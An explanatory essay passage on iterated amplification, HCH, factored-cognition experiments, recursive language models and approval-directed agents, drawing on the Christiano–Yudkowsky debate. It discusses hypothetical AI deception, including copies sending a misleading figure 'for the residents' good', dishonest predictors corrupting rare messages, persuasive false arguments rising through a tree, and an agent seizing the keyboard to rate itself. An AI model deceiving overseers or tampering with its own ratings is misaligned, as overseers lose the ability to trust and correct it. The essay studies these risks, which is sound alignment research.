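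Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, raised the further difficulty that people measure a Go program only by its ability to win, so they don't separate how capable it is from whether it is pursuing the right aim. An adviser can improve on one and get worse on the other. AlphaGo Zero's success is good evidence that a model can learn from its own amplified decisions, but little evidence about whether the officer's aims would survive the process.

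### How errors spread

Suppose an answer needs 100 sub-answers, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. How much an error matters depends on the question. One wrong price per square foot probably won't change which house the buyer chooses, but one false step invalidates a proof.

H could put each sub-question to three copies and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, if errors are independent. All 100 majority answers are then right about 97% of the time, for three times the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) extends this reasoning to very long tasks. It splits a task into single steps and, at each step, collects votes until one answer leads by a fixed margin.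 The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper calculates that a practical margin could make all of a million steps right even if a single reply is wrong almost one time in ten.

Copies of one model are not independent, however. They have the same weights, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, and that the rest is random. Voting removes nearly all of the random errors but none of the shared ones, so the chance that all 100 answers are right rises only to about 60%, and more votes barely change it.

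*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. On four data sets, the errors of two answers from the same model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91. The answers varied almost independently around the model's average answer to each question. Asking the model again therefore averages out this variation but doesn't correct the error in that average. Using different models helps, but their errors still had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are individually more accurate.

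A standard formula gives the size of this loss. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, then N votes are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of attempts would be equivalent to only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The same study concludes that telling each copy to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, doesn't solve the problem.

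Voting does work well on some problems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that repeated sampling with a vote raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points, which suggests that many mistakes there differ from one attempt to the next. *LEAD* (2026) shows that voting on each step is effective in the Tower of Hanoi, where errors are rare at every step. In Checkers Jumping, a few steps are hard, and there the model keeps settling on the same wrong move however many votes are taken. Moral errors seem more likely to resemble these hard steps, because a tendency to discount some people's interests would probably appear in every attempt.

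### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To answer a question about twelve shuffles, H asks X where the item is after six, and then where an item starting from that position will be after six more. H can directly look up only the result of a single shuffle. The other tasks were evaluating chains of assignments, adding up the values of a function over matching inputs, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding which labelled point a given point connects to.

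H in these experiments was a short hand-written program that split the questions up. The comparison model learned from correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown, and it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples. Errors accumulated slowly with depth. On the shuffling task, H′ with copies of X was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower.

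The shortest-path task used a method much like Christiano's search for the best plan. To find the first step of a path, H asks X for one, gets another candidate by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. X gradually learns short paths even though H doesn't know any at the outset. The danger Christiano saw in searching for plans doesn't arise here, because a path has a definite length and there is nobody for X to persuade.

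The experiments show that the loop can be stable without an external objective, which was the authors' main concern. They don't show whether people can split up real problems, and the paper says so explicitly. The method is meant for questions such as how two designs for a city's public transport compare, which the paper uses only as an illustration. H would ask about the designs' usefulness, cost and risks, and would then have to decide how much each factor matters. The authors hoped that X would learn these value judgments along with everything else.

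### Summarizing books in 2021

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written program with real people and chose a task with no answer key. They used GPT-3, a family of language models that could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, far less than a novel. An algorithm cut each book into sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized the joined summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level, and the researchers trained the model on both. The people could judge a high-level summary against the summaries below it without reading the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

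For the final test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average, and they often read like lists of events.

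Wu and colleagues found that scores for whole books were significantly lower than scores for any of the separate steps, which they attributed to errors accumulating up the tree of summaries. Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarized this as a proposal of marriage. They also worried that the method could miss themes, such as growing resentment, that build up through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Training on every level of the tree gave no improvement over training on one small part of it, and the last large model they trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before.

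This work left out some parts of amplification. The algorithm always split the text in the same way, so neither the model nor the people had to think of good sub-questions. The team also omitted the last stage of distillation, in which a single model would learn to summarize a whole book directly.

### Language models that call themselves

GPT-5, released in 2025, can take in 272,000 tokens at once, enough for most novels. But models still perform worse as their input grows, especially when the answer depends on nearly every line. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses this by storing the input as a variable in a programming environment. The model is given only a short description of the input, and writes code that splits the input and calls a language model on each piece. Because a call can work on text that the calling model has never read, this resembles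 strong HCH more than basic HCH.

One of their tests requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and 76.0 with three levels. An open model, Qwen3-Coder, gained much less from recursion and sometimes did worse with it. On a test of labelling and counting entries, its score fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues explain that it often wrote faulty code and extra levels passed the problem on to more calls.

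They also tested GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems. Recursion raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When they added hints about how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. In amplification, the person decides how to split a problem, and these results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in that decision.

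Splitting a problem into sub-problems has an advantage for learning. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this advantage using a small model that evaluates nested arithmetic expressions. One version wrote all its working in a single sequence. The other opened a separate context for each sub-problem and passed back only the answer. Both were almost perfect on problems no longer than those in training. When the working was 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the single-sequence version got 24.5% right and the recursive one 99.3%. The single-sequence version could learn shortcuts, such as copying an unrelated number nearby, whereas the recursive version never saw such numbers.

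The argument depends on each sub-problem containing everything needed to solve it. Someone can evaluate 3 + 4 on its own, but would need context from the rest of the novel to understand a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. Many moral questions also require context. For example, whether a promise binds someone may depend on how the other person obtained it.

These systems also differ from amplification in how they are trained. Zhang and colleagues improved one small model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 filtered transcripts from a larger one, and another by reinforcement learning on a task where a program can check the answer. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a single model when to delegate to copies of itself, how to word the sub-tasks and how to combine the results. But its sub-tasks were mostly smaller versions of the original task, and it trained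 the model separately for each field.

Amplification defines a good answer by how H splits questions and combines replies. Training that rewards correct final answers instead defines success by a check on the answer, so it reinforces any way of splitting the task that passes. Rewarding outcomes restores a win condition like the one in Go, and removes much of the risk that the copies will confirm each other's mistakes. But it works only where somebody can check the outcome, and nobody has an answer key for whether the city should ban the drug. It also doesn't reward the copies for asking what H would ask, so the limit of such training is whichever team scores best, which may have little in common with HCH.

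Two newer systems come closer to amplification. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write its own marking criteria for each sub-task and learn from the marks it gives itself, because a program can often check the final result but not the sub-tasks the model invents along the way. An outside judge helps train only the part that writes the criteria. As in amplification, the judgment inside the tree comes from within the system, but it is the model's rather than a person's. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) teaches delegation by example, using 7,705 training samples built from invented tasks with faked replies from the sub-calls. This resembles the training of H′ in 2018, but it teaches the mechanics of passing tasks on, not anyone's view of which questions matter.

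### Value questions, and what training loses

None of these experiments involved asking a model what anyone ought to do. Wu and colleagues came closest, since people have to decide what matters in a book before they can judge which summary is better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among techniques that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks. That seems slightly too strong for the book experiment, but it is fair for the full method, in which somebody has to choose the sub-questions.

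*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports the most relevant result, and it is discouraging. Delegating sub-tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely when the task was to detect deception by an AI assistant. The sub-tasks showed what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. With the drug ban, H's copies might likewise report accurately on deaths, policing costs and tax revenue without any of them considering whether the ban treats users with contempt. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a strong model to do the splitting, because splitting by people is hard to scale to complex tasks. The model, rather than the officer, would then choose which questions to ask about the ban.

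Amplification uses copies of a trained model, X, in place of HCH's exact copies of the person. X reproduces the officer's blind spots imperfectly and may also make mistakes that she never would. It is reliable only on the kinds of question it was trained on, so the designers have to anticipate every kind of sub-question that might come up in the tree. HCH doesn't require this, because a person can at least attempt a new kind of question.

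Distillation also discards the tree. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not follow the steps H used, and they consider this an advantage because treating a problem as a whole is often more efficient. But Wu and colleagues could trace a doubtful fact in a summary back to the page it came from, which they could not have done with a fully distilled model. If X recommends the ban, the officer can ask it for reasons, but she gets another answer from X, not a record of how it reached the recommendation.

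The loop also loses HCH's protection against drift, because each X learns from answers that the previous X helped write. A small bias in an early round can therefore affect what H reads in every later round, and her own views may shift in the same direction.

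## Whether a system made of trustworthy parts can be trusted

Drift of this kind would matter less if the design of HCH or amplification preserved the officer's values. The argument that it does starts with an officer who is honest and wants what is good for the city. A copy of her is just as honest, so a team of copies should be too, and so should a model trained to answer as the team does.

In a written exchange with Christiano in 2018, Yudkowsky objected that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy system. Good people could operate every component of a computer without knowing what the program was for, and their goodness wouldn't affect what it did. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts are not enough. His case needs three further premises. Hard questions must split into parts that a person can handle in the time available. Combining the parts must not introduce harmful optimization,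 meaning a search that pushes towards results the person would reject. Finally, the trained copy must be close enough to the person.

### Ought's experiments with human workers

To test whether hard questions can be split up, Ought gave the parts to people who could not see the whole. It calls this research programme factored cognition. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour online sessions with an app called Mosaic, which arranges questions in a tree much as HCH does (Ought, 2018). Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organization) and similar places. Nearly all the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

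The groups needed at least one to two hours for a question that one person can answer in five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time, and tentatively called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also suspected that the sessions had not reached the really difficult part.

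A second app, Relay, arranged people in a chain instead of a tree. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to somebody new. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, report that 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in 48 hours of work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The longest chain had 41 people and nearly seven hours in total. It probably failed because of one wrong line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes.

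The total of four is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because 48 hours across 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, and many chains stopped before a single competent player would have finished. Some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and nobody made a rigorous comparison with solo work. One player's recollections are more informative. They sometimes opened ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading, and they made the most progress when somebody had left a task that required no understanding of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code, and in those cases there is no such task to leave. Goldhaber and Evans called the experiment exploratory, drew no firm conclusion and did not continue it.

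Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that in March 2019 the organization switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to check answers in pieces. This suits the purpose better, since defenders of HCH say that judging an AI's proposals is the problem that most needs to be divisible into parts.

In the main experiment of this kind, Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

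Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full cases, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That would make it a cautious but useful filter, but Ought picked the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the best rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if the 25th percentile of its judgments was above 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges of the same step disagreed widely. The data also couldn't show whether cases with two levels worked better than cases with one, and HCH depends on extra levels helping.

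Some of the mistakes are easy to imagine in a tree of health officers. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The activists were called "rich kids" and "brats" in the quotations, and a judge who saw only those words might well accept the claim. Someone who had read the review would know that the activists were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered over thousands of characters of text and no short quotation contained it. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad the film had spread, but because of its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the difference, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

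Ought proposed fixes for both problems, such as written rebuttals and larger trees, but doesn't seem to have reported testing them with human workers. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai later asked what had happened, since the results seemed inconclusive and no further ones had appeared. By 2022 Ought was giving the sub-tasks to language models. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"* lists early progress on splitting up the task of judging the quality of evidence from randomized trials.

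### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he had expected the experiments to fail, because companies try to split up intellectual work every day and do it badly. He called his essay an uncharitable rant and said his considered views were kinder, but he meant the central claim. In his experience, most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies are incompetent anyway because they lack coordination and good ways to describe a task to someone who can't see the rest of the work.

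His example is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to close this gap for centuries but have found no general method. An engineer who joined the discussion described the same gap in design work, where the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, but only somebody who understood both lasers and algorithms would think of it.

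Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argues that controlling an AI involves a great many sub-problems, and that the method fails if there is even one that people can't split.

Wei Dai replied that economists attribute much of the waste in organizations to people wanting different things, so this waste might disappear among copies of one person, who want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone shared the goal and coordination was still difficult. Another participant agreed with him, describing a shared house whose residents trusted one another but argued for hours each week about pandemic rules. The residents stopped arguing when they put a price on each unit of infection risk. The price let people see what their actions cost the others, which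 goodwill alone had not done.

Shah argued instead that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, so a sophisticated procedure takes more training as the staff grows. In a tree that reuses one model, a procedure has to be taught only once, so the tree could use procedures that would take too much training for any company. Wentworth accepted this and added that if the case for HCH depends on it, its supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now.

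Ought's results don't show which of them is right. The Mosaic participants had only seven one-hour sessions over two months to develop shared procedures, and Relay players were often strangers. Before anyone played, Shah predicted that only an expert who could finish in under ten minutes would solve a hard puzzle, and Wentworth heard from a player that this was roughly what happened. Goldhaber and Evans describe one puzzle on which players quickly built on each other's work. But Wentworth's evidence covers far more kinds of work than Ought's, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects moral and political questions to divide as neatly as house-hunting.

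### Inventing what no worker understands

Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how a system of identical workers, each running for one day, could ever invent Hessian-free optimization. Each worker would start the day knowing only arithmetic and be able to understand algebra by the end of it.

Hessian-free optimization is a method of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and it can go faster if it takes account of how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The Hessian is a table of all those changes, with an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses only products of the Hessian with a direction v, which can be calculated without writing the table down. If g(θ) is the slope at weights θ, the product is approximately (g(θ + εv) −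 g(θ))/ε for a small number ε, and calculating it takes little more work than calculating two slopes.

Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no everyday metaphor. You can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any comparison would let someone without calculus use the method in a design, let alone invent it. If workers can't understand the idea in a day, the system can find it only by running a larger program that none of them follows, with each worker like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer without understanding it.

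Christiano's answer was that people, even people with little time, will eventually converge on good enough answers. A supporter of his approach estimated that somebody with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, given two billion years of reflection. HCH could supply that much working time. Two billion years is about 730 billion days, and a tree of one-day workers who each ask two questions has more workers than that by its fortieth level. But the estimate is for one person who remembers what they learned in earlier centuries, and Yudkowsky was asking whether 730 billion separate days of work could achieve the same result.

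Christiano also offered to settle the matter by experiment, though not with this example, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He wanted Yudkowsky to first name the tasks he expected to fail.

### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Even if the tree can solve the problem, the answer may not reflect the workers' good intentions. When Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe a large system of this kind in practice, Christiano described people who live for a day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

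The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies seem fluent to people outside. Yudkowsky adds that the man could not use the room to order the dinner he likes. His tastes have no effect on the output because he can't tell which characters are about food. Similarly, a copy of the officer who multiplies two numbers without knowing why can't object to the purpose. She may be free to write a different number, but she can't know when that would help.

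Christiano replied that he was not arguing that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks a system becomes harmful when some specific pressure selects for harmful results, as when training rewards a model for whatever gets a high score, and not just because it has many parts. His plan is to start with weak agents without such pressure, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search, and that "we're back to square one" if they do. On this account, the workers' ignorance would make the system less capable but not turn it against anyone.

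That distinction seems right, but combining workers can create such a pressure without anybody intending it. Wentworth describes a copy near the bottom of the tree who ignores her question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. Each copy above her passes the message on if she finds it compelling. Suppose one reply in ten thousand is like this. A tree with a million copies then contains about a hundred such messages, and the copies at each level pass on the ones they find most compelling, whether or not they are true. The message that reaches the top has been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even though every copy who passed it on meant well. Such messages are a weaker form of Christiano's "virus", since they only have to be somewhat better than others at getting repeated.

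One proposed remedy is to keep every message between copies very short, because it is hard to change somebody's outlook in 280 characters. But if the first message gets the reader to ask for another, a series of short messages could still change their outlook. Short messages also make it harder to pass on the context that Ought's judges lacked.

Wentworth thought that copies of himself might manage because they would watch for this danger, but he doubted this because most people probably believe the same of themselves. He would be more hopeful if the copies could run experiments, because these might catch a false claim before it reached the top. Experiments would help the officer's copies with death rates, though they wouldn't stop a moving but mistaken argument about what the city owes drug users.

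### Exact and approximate copies

Yudkowsky was most interested in Christiano's use of imitation. He explained why with the example of a program that solves the Rubik's Cube. Its designers can easily check that it solves the puzzle, but they can't easily rule out that it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. Training that rewards solved cubes selects for programs that solve them, whether or not those programs also do other things.

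An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem because its outputs have exactly the properties that the person's outputs would have. If the officer would never hide a transmitter in a program, neither would her exact copy. Yudkowsky was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, and would have been "pretty much okay" with giving him the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back. A perfect copy of Christiano would deserve the same trust.

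How safe an imperfect copy is depends heavily on the kind of imperfection. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would probably be almost as safe as a perfect one. But if the only guarantee is that people can't tell the copy from the original, it could have any feature that people can't detect, and those are the features the designers were worried about.

Testing the copy against the real person removes rare faults very slowly. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages, and corrupting a billion of them, one in a million, is enough to control its output. A dishonest predictor can therefore predict the person almost perfectly and reserve a probability of 10⁻⁶ for corrupted messages. It gives each genuine answer 1 − 10⁻⁶ times the probability that an honest predictor gives it, so each genuine answer multiplies the odds that it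 is the honest one by 1 − 10⁻⁶. A million answers only reduce the odds to about 37% of what they were. Reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million answers, and if each answer is a day of somebody's thought, that is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a few samples for each bad predictor, but by then he had become pessimistic about comparing predictors in this way at all.

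Exact imitation may also require a more powerful system than the task itself does. Yudkowsky compares beating Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of Go, with the harder task of playing so much like him that no scholar could tell the difference. A machine able to imitate the officer perfectly would have all her abilities and more, so the designers would need to control a very capable system before they could start.

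Christiano accepted nearly all of this. He said perfect imitation would work but was implausible, and that he did not rely on it. He proposed two other protections. In *informed oversight*, a more capable overseer examines the model's action with some access to its reasoning, and can tell whether the model chose the action for a hidden effect. The access might come from a second model that shares the first one's weights and learns to explain what it is doing. *Worst-case training* is for behaviour so rare that ordinary checks would miss it. Designers search for situations in which the model is likely to do something terrible, try to prove that it won't, or study its internal workings closely enough to see why it won't. The copy could then make many mistakes, as long as none came from a harmful search.

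The overseer has to be more capable than the model it examines, and amplification is supposed to provide that overseer. The argument is therefore an induction in which each trustworthy generation checks the next. A reader of Christiano's work noticed that the induction needs more than Christiano had stated. An overseer that does no harm itself and performs well on average may still fail to recognize an unusual kind of harm in the new model. It must also be able to detect every such violation and pass that ability on. Christiano called both requirements hard problems, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was "doomed".

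Replacing exact imitation with oversight also makes amplification a weaker substitute for idealized deliberation. An exact copy of the officer would weigh a drug user's liberty as she does, but a model that has only passed every check for hidden aims might weigh it differently without deceiving anyone. Christiano aimed for an assistant that tries to help its operators and leaves them in control, which is more modest than a substitute for their judgment.

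### A faithful copy may choose to mislead

Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, pointed out that a faithful HCH is an agent rather than a tool for answering questions, so it will lie, manipulate or refuse to answer wherever the person it copies would in the same position. The argument so far misses this risk because it treats a faithful copy as the safe case.

Suppose somebody asks for the capital of France, and the person knows that writing "42" will save the world and that anything else will doom it. A decent person writes "42", so a faithful HCH does too. In Collman's more realistic case, answering the question would improve the world slightly, but a different message would improve it a thousand times as much. A person who cares about the world sends the different message. For example, the city might ask the officer's tree for the policing costs of a ban, and the copies might conclude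 that the residents were about to make a terrible mistake and that a misleading figure would prevent it. The officer has never misled anyone at work, but she has also never had a million copies of herself agreeing with her, and Collman notes that people may behave differently when they have vastly more resources.

Collman was responding to a philosophy student's paper that described HCH as a trustworthy tool. The student answered that a first system could be meek, doing whatever research people assigned it, and could help them build a wiser one later. Collman replied that the case for trusting HCH is that it imitates the person. A meek version would have to stop imitating her whenever she would depart from the task, and the case for trusting it would not cover those moments. Designers could reject any output that strays from the question, but the copies would still have the same aims and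 would look for ways to send their message within the permitted answers.

Oversight is also harder if a faithful HCH might deceive people for their own good, because catching it in a deception would no longer prove that its training had gone wrong. CEV can also override a request, as when Fred asks for box A and gets box B. But CEV follows Fred's own extrapolated wishes, while HCH would act on the officer's opinion of what the residents need.

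### Which disputes an experiment could settle

Christiano thought that his disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about whether intellectual work can be broken into parts, and hoped to resolve it with simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results. Nobody seems to have run that test. Recent experiments in which language models delegate sub-tasks come closest, and their results are mixed. They also can't be used to settle the question about Hessian-free optimization directly, because the models were trained on a large share of published text, which includes descriptions of it. A fair test would train a model on data that leaves out a whole subject, then check whether many short runs of the model could rediscover it.

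Researchers could test the spread of persuasive messages more easily, by planting a persuasive but false argument near the bottom of a tree and measuring how often it reaches the top. Oversight is harder to test conclusively, because an overseer that finds a planted fault has shown only that it can find faults of that kind. Collman's conclusion follows from the meaning of "faithful", so it needs no experiment, but designers could measure how often a trained model departs from its task when the people it imitates would have done so.

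By 2023 Christiano himself thought it unlikely that amplification would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress. Much of his doubt came from *obfuscated arguments*, which have so many plausible steps that nobody can tell which one is wrong, even though at least one is. Someone following Ought's rule, which is to accept a claim when every step passes, would accept such an argument. Each step has a small chance of error, and these chances add up, as they do across sub-answers in amplification, but no judge has a reason to reject any particular step. Christiano saw little sign that this was yet a practical problem for systems only modestly better than people.

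## Approval-directed agents: doing what an overseer would rate highest

An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano described the idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay, four years before he published tests of amplification. If the city's health officer were the overseer, an agent in her office might compare publishing a warning about the drug, surveying the people who use it, and doing nothing. She wouldn't have to rate these options herself, because the agent would predict the ratings she would give after a few hours' thought.

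Doubts about amplification don't automatically apply to approval-directed agents. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* treats the two ideas as separate foundations of Christiano's work (IDA is short for iterated distillation and amplification). Christiano wanted to build an approval-directed agent, which wouldn't lie to its supervisors, for instance, because they wouldn't want it to. Amplification was a way of building it, and someone who expects amplification to fail could look for another.

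### Rating actions instead of outcomes

A goal-directed agent takes the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | a], the expected value of the resulting world w. An approval-directed agent maximizes E[R(a)], where R(a) is the overseer's considered rating of the action itself. If a sacrifice is the move most likely to win a chess game, a goal-directed program plays it, but an approval-directed program passes it up if the overseer would still think it a blunder after hours of study.

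Christiano accepts this loss because, as he argues in *Indirect decision theory*, people can judge actions more easily than whole worlds. He thinks the machines people are likely to build soon don't need an overseer who can evaluate the entire future of the universe.

How precisely designers can define R depends on how many concepts the machine shares with people. In Christiano's easy case, the machine can assign a probability to any English sentence, so its designers can ask what rating from 0 to 1 the overseer would give an action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think. He keeps the time short partly because much longer reflection might change the overseer's priorities. At the opposite extreme, the machine can interpret only exact mathematical statements, and the designers need something like his 2012 brain model. Language models have since brought the easy case much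 closer, although their answers to the designers' question may still be wrong.

Christiano thought approval was harder still to define for a machine that can learn it only from examples, and he was less comfortable with that case. At each step the agent predicts a rating for every action and takes the one with the highest prediction. The overseer may later enter a rating for any past action. A clever enough agent will work out that "approval" means whatever rating somebody eventually enters. Christiano argues that it still won't try to influence that rating, because it chooses actions by their predicted ratings and doesn't plan to raise later ones. But he notes that the predictions depend on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose the agent can seize the keyboard. If it expects that it would then enter a perfect rating for doing so, seizing the keyboard has the highest predicted rating,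 and the prediction comes true. If it expects to leave the keyboard alone, that prediction also comes true. As with considered judgment, the definition allows more than one consistent answer.

### Raising the limit on ability

The agent acts only on options that look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well the agent can do. Christiano's most practical reason for not having the overseer do the work herself is that the ratings are hypothetical, so she can oversee a thousand agents without being present.

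For the same reason, the agent can predict what she would say with more time than anyone could give her, or with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. She can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, she might rate each choice of which line of play to examine next, instead of the final move. If the agent makes billions of such choices per second and she can hypothetically think hard about each one, the whole system may play far better than she does. It may also make decisions too subtle for her to understand, which Christiano calls "a feature, not a bug".

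Even without these aids, an agent can outperform its overseer if she is better at judging than at doing. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a simple version of this. Let V(s) be the total reward the overseer would expect if she acted alone from situation s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the total she would expect if the agent took action a now and she acted alone after that. If her ratings equal Q, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a). Her own choice is among the options, so the highest Q(s, a) is at least V(s). A standard theorem extends the result to an agent that chooses this way at every step. It never does worse than she would, and it does better wherever she would recognize a good action she wouldn't have thought of.

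The proof assumes that her ratings are accurate and that the reward measures what she cares about. The first assumption is reasonable in some kinds of work. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, told Filan (2025) in an interview that he often sees a research proposal he would never have come up with and knows at once that somebody should do it. Moral questions may be different, because much of what makes it hard for people to decide whether the city should ban the drug also makes it hard for them to judge someone else's answer.

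### The bridge

The overseer also has to choose a rating scale, and an obvious one leads to disaster. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

Suppose the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, and waiting is best if it isn't. An agent that is 99% sure the bridge is sound therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so it crosses. A fatal crossing and a pointless delay both get 0, so the agent does whatever is most likely to be best.

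One remedy is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the results are. Say that the overseer rates a fatal crossing −200, a safe crossing 1, a needless wait 0.9, and a wait that avoids a collapse 1. The expected ratings are then:

- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200) = −1.01
- waiting: 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.901

The agent waits. With these numbers, it would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about 1 in 2,000. At a 1% risk, any penalty worse than about −8.9 for a fatal crossing would make it wait, so the exact figure matters little.

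Christiano's other remedy is to rate the action by what the agent knew. The overseer rates crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. An agent that is unsure then expects a low rating for crossing, whether or not the bridge is safe. He recommends using both remedies, and says they are easier to apply if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

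Both remedies make the overseer's job harder. To set the penalties, she has to assign numbers to outcomes, which approval-direction was supposed to make unnecessary, though she only needs numbers for what might happen at this bridge. To rate the agent by what it knew, she has to be able to inspect its reasoning. Christiano also suggests that when the stakes are high, she should sometimes make the agent consult her directly even if it already knows what she wants, so that it will also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

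### From a weak overseer to a strong one

Christiano presents approval-direction as a more realistic form of indirect normativity. The designers start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, then improve both together. The agent might suggest how to define a better overseer, advise the current overseer while she rates, or oversee a more powerful successor. He expects this process "to converge to the desired limit" and says it requires only that simple overseers approve of scaling up to more powerful overseers and can recognize appropriate improvements.

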